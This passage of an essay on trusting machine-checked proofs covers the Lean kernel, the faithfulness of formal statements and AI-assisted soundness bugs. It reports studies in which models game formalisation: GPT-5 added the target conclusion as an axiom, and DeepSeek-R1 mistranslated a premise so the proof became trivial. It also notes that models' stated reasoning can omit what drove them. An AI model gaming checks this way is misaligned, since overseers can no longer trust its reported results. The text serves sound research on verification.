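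To trust the machine's answer, Pollack proposes reading the checker, which can be much shorter than the proof. The checker's length matters. Pollack reports a remark by J Moore, a co-author of the theorem prover NQTHM, that for years the program was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so anyone who wanted to believe those proofs would have done better to read them.

Pollack also rejects another researcher's proposal to use cryptography to certify that a proof tool had already checked a theorem, so that nobody would need to check it again. Pollack argues that a proof checker should accept a theorem only by checking a proof of it. With a cryptographic certificate, readers would again be relying on where the theorem came from.

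At about the same time George Necula applied the idea to computer programs that come from strangers. His method, proof-carrying code (1997), works in four steps:

1. The computer that will run the program, called the host, publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The program's author sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
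3. The host works out from the program itself the exact formula that has to hold if the program is safe.
4. A small checker on the host confirms that the proof proves that formula.

The usual alternative, a digital signature, shows who wrote a program and leaves the user to decide whether to trust that person. With proof-carrying code, the host checks a proof sent with the program, so it doesn't need to know the author. If someone tampers with the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program is still provably safe. The host also writes the formula to be proved, so the author can't substitute an easier one. Comparator guards against the same substitution in theorems by starting from a trusted copy of the statement.

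### Computer proof as knowledge

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to check 1,834 map fragments, too many for a person to work through. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that people who accepted the theorem were relying on the empirical belief that carefully written programs reliably give true results. He concluded that experiment had entered mathematics. To illustrate, he imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who come to accept "Simon says" as a proof because Simon is a genius.

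Tymoczko's argument does affect step 1. The verdict on a screen depends on the chips, the compiler and the operating system as well as on the statement and the proof. Pollack concedes this and thinks that trusting the verdict is really different from following a proof in one's own head, because believing the machine means believing some physics. He also says that people can rerun the same checker with different compilers and processors, and that independent platforms are very unlikely to make the same mistake.

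The dependence on hardware doesn't undermine step 4, because it is the same for every author. The same chips check a famous mathematician's proof and the random script's, so any doubt about the chips lowers confidence in both equally and gives no reason to ask which author was honest.

The four-colour proof also differed from a modern certificate because a sceptic had to trust the programs that produced it. Appel and Haken had written those programs specially for their theorem, and the output was the evidence. Pollack suggested turning searches of this kind into formal proofs that independent checkers could accept. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, so believing the theorem no longer requires trust in the programs of 1976. Accepting Simon's word requires the same kind of trust as accepting the output of the original programs, because Simon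 offers nothing that anyone else can check.

The philosopher Tyler Burge replied to Tymoczko in 1998 that we can rely on a computer the way a mathematician relies on memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma yesterday is entitled to trust that memory without testing it, unless they have a reason for doubt, and still knows the lemma by reasoning. Burge argued that a computer's output can likewise give a priori knowledge, meaning knowledge that rests on reason and not on observation.

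Burge's reply fits a kernel better than a language model. People know which rule of logic the kernel applies at every step, and the kernel does what a patient person would do by hand. Nobody can yet describe in that way how a large neural network reaches an answer. If Burge is right, the kernel's transparent check can give a person a priori knowledge of a theorem that an opaque model proved.

Burge also argued that people can gain purely a priori knowledge from what others tell them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that he later came to see this as a large mistake, because hearing or reading the words involves perception. The same reasoning seems to apply to a message on a screen. In Kai-Yee Wong's summary, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker contended that Tymoczko's view would make typical mathematical proofs empirical as well.

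Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, is less worried about the label. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, holds that it is usually much harder to get a proof past a machine than past a knowledgeable mathematician, and that machine proofs suffer from too much detail rather than from gaps. The argument about certificates requires that the check be reliable and that its reliability not depend on the proof's author, whether or not the resulting knowledge is a priori. None of these philosophers gives a reason to doubt that the check's reliability is independent of the author.

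### Whether proofs need readers

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) challenge step 4 more directly in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argue that a proof on its own does little to raise confidence in a theorem. People come to believe the theorem because colleagues discuss the proof, referees read it, and others restate, generalise and use the result without running into contradictions. They were criticising the formal verification of programs, whose proofs they thought were so long and dull that nobody would read them. This process could therefore never begin, and people could believe the proofs only blindly or not at all. On this view, a kernel's acceptance of a proof supports a claim only if people have some independent reason to trust the kernel.

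Pollack accepts that social scrutiny makes mathematics credible, and argues that formal proofs are subject to it too. People can examine the checker, run other checkers on the same proof and publish what they find. A few well-studied checkers can then serve everyone, even if users prefer many different tools for finding proofs. People scrutinise one short program over many years instead of a new long proof each time, and the program gradually gains credibility, as De Millo and colleagues thought only theorems could. They also predicted that a verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for a real program. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about mathematics, not software, but at 13 million lines it shows that length alone no longer prevents a successful check.

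An example in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" shows what a checker could add. An American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's, though both had strong reasons to look for one. Opinion moved towards the Americans only when a third group obtained the same result. Had both groups been able to write their proofs formally, a sound kernel would have rejected at least one of them, provided both had formalised the same statement.

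The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered the essay that year in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later complained that the essay set up a false choice between ignoring verification and an unrealistic version that only the most naive supporters of verification wanted.

Two of the three authors have since extended their case to AI. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) responded to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers by listing what a reader of the Lean-checked ones has to trust. Their list contains the model's chain of reasoning, the translation into Lean, the version of Lean and the engineers who wrote the kernel.

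The version of Lean and the engineers belong on the list because they can affect soundness. The translation belongs there only in part, because a reader has to make sure the model translated the statement correctly, but if it mistranslated the proof, the result is either a different valid proof or a file the kernel rejects. The model's chain of reasoning doesn't belong there, since the kernel never receives it. DeMillo and Lipton also write that neither machine-generated proofs nor Lean checks should gain authority "on the basis of provenance alone". This agrees with step 4, which gives no weight to provenance either way.

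Their strongest complaint is that a checked proof conveys a single bit, verified or not, and that a proof nobody can read teaches mathematicians nothing. That may be true, and *Epistemic Value of Proof* likewise argues that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable as a source of knowledge. But understanding why a theorem holds is a separate aim from establishing that it does, and the argument about certificates concerns only the second.

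Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue that proofs by language models lack proper mathematical justification, and that checking can't supply it because people find these proofs harder to check than human ones. This is a good reason to be careful with a model's proof in ordinary prose, where a tired reader may miss a bad step, but it has less force against a formal proof. The kernel checks every step, however fluent or confusing the proof is, and the justification lies in the derivation, whether or not the author understood it.

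### An exchange between Timothy Chow and Terence Tao

In November 2025 mathematicians argued about whether a proof's origin matters in an online thread, *Discussion* (2025), that Buzzard opened. He posted a slide from a talk in which the mathematician Emily Riehl proposed that nobody should accept AI-generated mathematical text as a proof until it has been formally verified. Timothy Chow, another mathematician, objected to singling out AI. He wrote that if someone has checked an argument properly, "then its origin doesn't matter, surely?"

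Terence Tao replied that people searching for a proof gain insights by trying strategies, comparing earlier work and learning from failures, and that some of these insights find their way into the paper, even into its notation and the order of its steps. A machine-generated proof may be completely correct and pass every test, yet lack these insights. Tao took Riehl's proposal as a way to make sure that the mathematical literature keeps both correctness and insight.

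Chow was discussing whether the theorem is true, and Tao grants that a machine's proof can settle that. Tao was discussing what else mathematicians gain from the work. Chow agreed that both matter, though he thought Riehl mainly wanted to stop a flood of plausible but wrong proofs.

Riehl then explained why she would ask more of AI than of people. There is usually more evidence for a human proof than appears on the page, because the author can often supply a missing argument and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. In the formula, P(C | G) is high for a competent mathematician before any formal check. Riehl's double standard fits the screening-off argument, because origin is useful evidence when there is no certificate, so it makes sense to demand a certificate from authors whose proofs are less reliable without one.

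Eric Vergo, a former engineer who called himself barely a mathematician, soon posted to the thread more than 3,000 lines of Lean about Chebyshev polynomials and roots of unity. Claude Code had written nearly all of it over about 100 hours. Everything compiled, but Vergo didn't understand some of the statements or proof techniques, and he didn't claim that the proof was valid. Chow answered that if Lean code consistently compiles, only two kinds of error are possible from a mathematician's point of view: either the theorem's statement is not what it seems (a failure of step 3), or there is a major bug in Lean or the code it relies on (a failure of step 2). Vergo's lack of expertise left him unable to judge the statement, but it did not add a third kind of error.

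Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, proposed a rule to make that judgement easier for others. An AI-generated project would count only if it put the main statement in a file that imported nothing except Mathlib and put the proof in a separate file. A reviewer could then read the short file and let the kernel check the thousands of lines of proof.

Vergo also suggested that AI could preserve some of what Tao feared losing, because an agent working with Lean leaves a log of its attempts, error messages and changes of strategy. Tao agreed, based on his experience with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions. He found the records of its intermediate attempts in some ways more interesting than the results. Lean's error messages in an agent's log reliably record what happened, but the model's explanations of its choices may not reflect how it made them.

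### Where the argument stops

The argument gives no assurance about the model, since the n² + n proof receives the same verdict whichever of the three authors wrote it. A proof of a hard theorem is some evidence that its author can prove hard theorems, but not that the author's account of the work is true.

Nor does the argument cover an answer without a certificate, even if the model that gave it has 1,000 accepted proofs behind it.

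A single piece of work can also be only partly machine-checked. In the patent system mentioned earlier, a machine-learning component computes match scores, which Lean then uses in its calculations. Lean's kernel can confirm that a conclusion follows from the scores but not that the scores are correct, so any conclusion that depends on them is only as reliable as the component that produced them.

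*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes a similar boundary in hardware design. Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to the design files. No general tool exists for bringing later descriptions of the circuit into Lean, so separate programs, which compare circuits by a different method, check that those descriptions match the design files. Anyone who relies on the finished circuit therefore has to trust those programs as well as the kernel.

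## Whether the formal statement says what people meant

Step 3 of the argument about certificates requires the formal statement to mean what people intended. The kernel can't test this, and a mistranslated statement may still have a valid proof.

### Fermat's Last Theorem with zero allowed

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. On his blog, Xena, Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance. With small changes, it reads:

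```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers n, a, b and c, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not cⁿ. Lean compiles this without errors, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This kind of mistake usually does limited harm. A sound kernel won't accept a proof of a false statement, so an author who tries to prove this one will fail and eventually look for the reason. The harm is greater if a system can either prove or disprove the statement, because the kernel would accept a disproof of the faulty version, and the system could report it as a machine-checked disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

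Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are worse. Suppose someone notices the problem with zero and adds an assumption that the numbers are positive, but accidentally writes it about every natural number instead of about a, b and c:

```
theorem fermat_vacuous (pos : ∀ k : ℕ, 0 < k)
    (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n :=
  absurd (pos 0) (Nat.lt_irrefl 0)
```

The assumption `pos` is false because 0 is a natural number and is not greater than 0. The last line applies `pos` to 0 to get 0 < 0, which contradicts the library fact it cites, that no number is less than itself. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepts the proof. The same line would prove that aⁿ + bⁿ always equals cⁿ. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous because no case meets its assumptions, so it makes no claim about any case. The file contains no `sorry` and no added axiom.

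An author can rule out a vacuous theorem by finding one example that meets every assumption. If the assumptions are only that a, b and c are positive and n is at least 3, then a = b = c = 1 and n = 3 will do. This is harder when the assumptions describe complicated objects. Two definitions hundreds of lines apart may contradict each other, and finding an example may be a research problem.

### Statements that need thousands of lines

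The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only arithmetic, so a reader can check it in a minute. Other statements use concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet define. Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. All of that code is for stating the conjecture, and none of it is a proof.

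Buzzard also discusses the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The list includes 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no general family. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library, and about 5,600 of these contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

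Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This makes sense for some errors. The theorem claims that the list is complete, so if a faulty definition replaced a sporadic group with some other group, the list would have a gap and the theorem would be false. A proof is much weaker evidence against errors that make the theorem easier to prove than the real one, such as a definition on the list that accidentally covers too many groups or a definition of "simple" that covers too few.

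By Buzzard's count, about 38 of the 290 theorems that come with Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release have code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement already. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, so the mistake would be the reader's if they took "comes with Lean code" to mean "checked in Lean".

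The other 252 or so may well be fine, and Buzzard has no reason to expect them to fail his tests. But no one had tested them systematically when he wrote in November. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), a group of Lean experts, wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the release's written results differ from their formal versions in subtle or significant ways.

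A mismatch matters most when people can't rely on the written proof instead. Avigad and colleagues describe OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. They say little doubt remains that the solution is correct, even though the written proof is mostly incomprehensible. Confidence in that result comes from the Lean check, so it can be no greater than confidence that the Lean statement says what people meant.

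### Errors in benchmarks and translations

Both people and machines make these mistakes. Researchers often test AI provers on miniF2F, a set of competition and school problems that people have stated in formal languages. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited 635 published proofs on this benchmark by two AI provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. Every proof passed the kernel-level audit. None used `sorry`, and the only added axioms were those that trust Lean's compiler, which 11 of the Kimina proofs needed.

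They then used a program that compares texts by meaning to score how closely each formal statement matched its problem in ordinary language. On DeepSeek's test problems, it marked 15.2 percent of statements as misaligned. The program could easily miss a swapped inequality sign, and it could also flag a harmless rewording. However, the overall rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the rate human experts had found in an earlier project. If the 15.2 percent figure is roughly right, a prover could solve the whole benchmark with perfect proofs and still leave about one in seven of the original problems unproved.

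The audit also found that the "released proofs" of a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, were only the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of each proof. Running the code through Lean and listing the axioms would reveal this at once, but no such command can detect a formal statement that doesn't match what people meant.

AI translators add a different kind of error. Autoformalisation can be used to check a model's chain of thought by translating each step into a Lean statement and running a prover on it. This works only if the translator turns a wrong step into a false statement. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translators do this.

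Cornish and colleagues started with 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors. For each step, GPT-5.2 wrote a version that kept most of the wording but contained a mistake. Eight AI systems translated both versions into formal statements, and a prover then tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover refutes the translation of a correct step, the translator has introduced an error. If it proves the translation of a wrong step, the translator has removed an error, which the researchers call "silent correction".

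One wrong step involved the equation 3ˣ = 5. The researchers had created it by changing 45 to 51 in the original step. A translator called Kimina correctly made x a real number in the original but made it a natural number in the altered version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption can't hold and the wrong conclusion follows from it, as in `fermat_vacuous`. Someone using Kimina to check the reasoning would see a proof of a wrong step.

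All four translators trained specifically for this task silently corrected many wrong steps. Goedel, which translated correct steps best, had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that silent correction is a side effect of training translators to produce Lean that can be proved. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected steps significantly less often.

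Some of the altered steps may still have been true, but this can't explain much of the result, because a panel of AI judges considered 97.8 percent of the alterations effective and human annotators mostly agreed. Repeating the experiment with alterations made by simple text rules left the ranking of the specialised translators unchanged. However, the test can miss failures, because a translator that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every wrong step into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score while discarding their content. The measured rates are therefore lower bounds on how often translations are unfaithful.

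### Whether models exploit the gap

A translator that repairs an error may be doing what its training made likely. It would be more worrying if a model that couldn't prove a claim changed the statement until it could. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this. It defines "formalization gaming" as translation errors that let a proof compile when a faithful translation would have prevented it. The definition depends only on the outcome, not on what the model intended.

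Their 303 problems give some premises in English, followed by a conclusion that may be true, false or, in one of the two problem sets, uncertain. The model translates the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then tries to prove the theorem or its negation. This setting gives a model a lot of room to cheat, because it makes up all the axioms itself and no library constrains them. Kim and colleagues ran each problem three times in each of four conditions:

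| Condition | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Translate, prove, and choose the answer freely |
| Directed | Prove a given answer or report failure, once for "true" and once for "false" |
| Nudged | As in Directed, with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and no example of reporting failure |
| Two-stage | Translate first, then prove the theorem from the fixed translation in a second step |

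Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in the first three conditions, where one model did both tasks in a single pass. In the baseline, the models' definite answers were right 94 to 98 percent of the time. When the task was to prove the wrong answer, the models mostly reported failure. A language model acting as judge examined 124 wrong answers from these conditions and found that 95 rested on faithful translations. The nudge had some effect, but the counts are small. Unfaithful translations accounted for 35 percent of the wrong answers in that condition (17 cases), compared with 16 percent in the other two combined (12 cases).

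The directed runs also gave a direct test, because if a model proves both a conclusion and its negation, either its two translations differ or the premises contradict each other. In one problem set, most of these cases came from contradictory premises. One problem states both that James works in the lab and that he does not. If a model translates these premises faithfully, it can prove anything from them without cheating.

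The results changed when Kim and colleagues separated translation from proof. In the second stage, they gave the model a fixed translation and told it not to change it. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed further, it added the conclusion it was supposed to prove. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed translation, but it made its errors earlier, when translating the premises.

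One problem shows both patterns. A premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion says that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule linking Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't reach the conclusion, and then added the conclusion as an axiom. It answered "uncertain" because it had identified the axiom as illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the last summer Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion and the proof trivial. It answered "true", the expected answer, and the judge missed the mistranslation.

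DeepSeek-R1's stated reasoning had included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". In another problem, the model translated a conclusion about a design by Max as one about a design that Max adores. The change appeared in its reasoning, and the judge missed this too. Here the chain of thought helped show that a valid proof had proved the wrong thing, which was much less evident from the Lean file alone.

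The experiment covers only two models from 2025, fairly short problems, and mild pressure to cheat. The judge made mistakes in both directions, including six missed errors in a sample of 50 cases that the researchers checked by hand. Some unfaithful translations may also have gone unnoticed because the answers were correct.

A newer model did better on a real project. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes verifying the mathematics of one of the company's own papers, and reports that the company never caught Claude Opus adding axioms or taking similar shortcuts. When a mistake in the part of the code that people had to trust made a theorem weaker, Claude still proved the stronger version that the original paper claimed, although the weaker one would have been easier. This is one company's account of one project and covers only what the company noticed, but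 it shows that a model doesn't always exploit a gap in the statement.

### Comparing a statement with a trusted copy

Comparator, a program that checks a submission against a trusted copy of the theorem, can catch GPT-5's mistake. It would reject a file with the conclusion added as an axiom.

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suits this method well because Mathlib already contained a statement of the theorem, which people had written and reviewed long before Claude produced its proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a comparator confirmed that Claude had proved this statement from the three standard axioms. A reader therefore has to trust only Mathlib's short statement and can ignore the 29,500 intermediate theorems that Claude proved.

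The comparison would not have caught DeepSeek-R1's mistake, because the error was in the copy that the second stage treated as correct. If Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem were the trusted copy, Comparator would accept only submissions with the same problem with zero. A match is a reason to trust the submitted statement only if someone already has a reason to trust the original.

Exact comparison can also be too strict. One author may write that a is greater than 0 and another that a is not 0, which mean the same thing for natural numbers. Researchers sometimes ask a prover to derive each statement from the other instead. This test needs restrictions on what the prover may use, because a prover that can prove both statements from scratch can "derive" each without using the other. If it could prove Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, the test would count that theorem as equivalent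 to 1 + 1 = 2.

Kim and colleagues could not use these methods, because their models made up new predicates and axioms for every problem and no reference translation existed. There is also no reference translation for a theorem that nobody has stated formally before, which includes many of the results in OpenAI's release. A person can test the definitions on known cases, as Tsoukalas and colleagues required for the OEIS sequences, but a definition that gives the first ten terms correctly may still give a wrong eleventh term.

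### What a verified program has to do

The same question arises in software verification. A theorem about a program states that the program meets a specification, which is a formal statement of what it must do. Mathematicians usually agree on what a conjecture means before anyone proves it, but for most programs, nobody has written down everything the program should do.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. They automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications instead of asking Claude to decide what the libraries should do, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains. A fuzz test is a small program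 that feeds a library many random inputs and checks for crashes. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq.

Obtaining specifications this way removes much of the risk that the formal statement differs from what people meant, because the tests came from outside the model and "the program doesn't crash" is a simple property that people can understand. The proof also covers far more inputs than any test could. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

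The guarantee is still much narrower than "these libraries are secure". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls into a library. They show that the test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The proofs do not cover parts of a library that no test reaches, or any difference between the model and a real machine.

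The larger omission is errors that don't crash the program. A login function that accepts every password can run without crashing, and so can a payment function that charges the wrong account. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such errors, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, so a no-crash specification mostly leaves them out. To prove that they are absent, someone would have to write out the implicit rules for each program.

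A richer specification has gaps too. Ten AI agents built a compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that, for all data smaller than one gigabyte, compressing the data and then decompressing the result returns the original. Users clearly want this, but a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy this theorem alone. The theorem also doesn't cover compressed files that came from elsewhere, possibly from an attacker. Other theorems about lean-zip cover the compression format itself.

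kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when the blog's author had Claude attack lean-zip, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know that the code was verified. In more than 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which trusted a size given in the file and could run out of memory. The agents had proved no theorems about that part. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, which could reserve too little memory for a very large request. The theorems about lean-zip take the runtime's correctness for granted.

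Neither bug contradicts anything the agents proved. The blog compares the result to a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, in which researchers found bugs in the unverified front end and none in the verified optimisation passes. Both cases are good evidence that verification works where people apply it. They are also a reason to be suspicious of the phrase "verified program", since the theorem usually covers only part of the program that users run.

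A proof may also concern a description of the code instead of the code itself. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of a software kit and look for errors, which led to 16 proposed fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that this doesn't establish that the code is correct, because the proofs apply only to the formal version and its specification. If the AI's formal version leaves out a feature of the real code, a proof about it can't rule out bugs in that feature. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in the claim that specification is now the hard part. The lean-zip bugs still support that claim, because ten agents could produce the proofs but nobody had asked for a theorem about the archive reader.

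### When the model writes the statement

The screening-off argument depends on the kernel being unable to accept a proof when the claim is false. That holds only if the formal statement expresses the intended claim. When the model writes the statement, it may fail to prove the intended claim and instead produce a valid proof of an easier one, and the chance of this depends on the model.

In the earlier table, a person gave the claim from the model with the invented story a 70 percent chance of being true on the model's word alone, and the model had a 60 percent chance of producing an accepted proof if the claim was true. Suppose the model also writes the formal statement and nobody reads it. The table below shows how far an accepted proof should then raise belief in the claim, for three made-up chances that the model gets a proof accepted when the claim is false.

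| Chance of an accepted proof if the claim is false | Belief once the kernel accepts the proof |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 97% |
| 40% | 78% |

The kernel is equally sound in all three rows, but the rows differ in how often the model mistranslates in its own favour, either by mistake or because it is biased toward reporting success. The certificate was supposed to make these properties of the model irrelevant.

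The model's stated reasoning therefore becomes useful evidence about the theorem again. If the model writes that a reading of a premise makes the theorem trivial, that is important information for an overseer. The absence of such a remark is weaker evidence that the theorem is not trivial, because models in the hint experiments often left out what had influenced them.

Giving the translation to a second model helps only if that model is more reliable, as DeepSeek-R1's errors in the first stage show. If a person reads and understands the statement and every definition it depends on, nobody has to rely on a model for the translation. It then doesn't matter who wrote the statement or why, just as it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. This takes minutes for Fermat's Last Theorem. For the classification of finite simple groups, it means reading 5,600 lines, about 2 percent of the code that the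 statement file imports, and the reader must know both Lean and the sporadic groups.

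## When the checker itself is wrong

Even a reader who understands every definition in a formal statement still depends on the kernel being sound, which is step 2 of the argument about certificates. Lean's developers write on its home page that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". In the summer of 2026, people and AI models found several ways to make that kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones.

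### What a user of Lean has to trust

The strictest check described in the Lean Language Reference uses Comparator with a second, independently written kernel. The user still assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that Comparator and its sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which it builds the proof) work correctly, and that no bug affects both kernels at once. The kernels also depend on other software and on hardware.

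| What has to be right | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The logic | Its rules could allow a contradiction |
| The axioms | An author could add a false one |
| The kernel's code | It could skip a check that the logic requires |
| The compiler and supporting libraries | They could make a correct kernel compute a wrong answer |
| The hardware | A chip or memory fault could change the verdict |

The axioms are the easiest to check, because Lean lists them. That list also shows when a proof relies on the compiler. Lean can save time on a long calculation by running it as compiled code and accepting the result through an extra axiom. Comparator can't recheck a proof that relies on this shortcut, so the strictest check requires avoiding it.

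To trust the logic, a user needs some reason to think it is consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction in it. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Logicians therefore prove conditional results, such as "if set theory is consistent, so is Lean's logic".

The proof translates every type into a set and every object of that type into a member of the set. Lean's proposition `False`, which should be unprovable, becomes the empty set. If every rule of Lean respects the translation, a proof of `False` would become a member of the empty set, so set theory would contain a contradiction too.

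To reassure mathematicians, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that gives translations between the two systems in both directions. The set theory is ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics, plus an assumption that there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves a closer match. Any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in that set theory.

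If Lean is consistent, some kinds of theorems it proves must be true, but not all. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) applies this standard distinction from logic to Lean certificates. A counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would be four numbers that anyone could check by arithmetic. If one existed, Lean could prove that it works, which would contradict a Lean proof of the theorem. So if Lean is consistent and proves Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem is true.

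The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. If the conjecture is false, some number never reaches 1, but no finite calculation is sure to reveal this. A consistent system could therefore in principle prove the conjecture even though it is false. Ruling that out requires soundness, which is a stronger property than consistency.

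All of this concerns the logic on paper. The kernel is a program meant to implement that logic, and the 2026 bugs were places where it did so incorrectly.

### The kernel bugs of July and August 2026

A Lean file can contain programs, such as new tactics, that run while Lean builds the file. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found a kernel bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the bug to get a false theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator keeps the two in separate processes, so the bug did not affect its users. The developers released a fix on July 22.

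Three days later Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that a proof of this kind could get past Comparator as well. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it. That settled the matter, because anyone can see that a proof of `False` is wrong without knowing about the Collatz conjecture. The developers had a fix an hour later and released a new version the same day.

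De Moura explains that the kernel did not check one part of certain complicated type definitions. The part of Lean that reads ordinary source code does check it, so a person who wrote an invalid definition in the usual way would have got an error. The logic forbids these definitions, so this was a programming mistake and not a flaw in the logic.

Kumar's file also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug, but the week-old version used for the check had an unrelated one, which its developers had already fixed. The false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

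Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in the kernel, and the developers fixed what it found. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on August 10, classifies five of the fixed bugs as soundness bugs. Two of these, including the Collatz one, could get past Comparator if the user ran it without an outside checker such as nanoda.

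Further fixes followed on August 21, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) shows how varied the causes were:

- Nanoda also accepted one of the bogus proofs. The developers corrected the faulty test behind it, then found that another file contained an old copy with the same mistake.
- An OpenAI agent turned a different mistake into two separate false proofs. Nanoda rejected both.
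- A memory error in Lean's runtime could corrupt the kernel on a machine with enough free memory.
- Older versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large numbers, could give wrong results in rare cases.

Lean is not unusual in having such bugs. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers, which are programs that search for solutions to logical formulas. The solvers include z3, which many verification tools rely on. Some of the solvers wrongly reported that a formula had no solution, which a verification tool can take to mean that a program has no bug.

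### A calculation with a fallible checker

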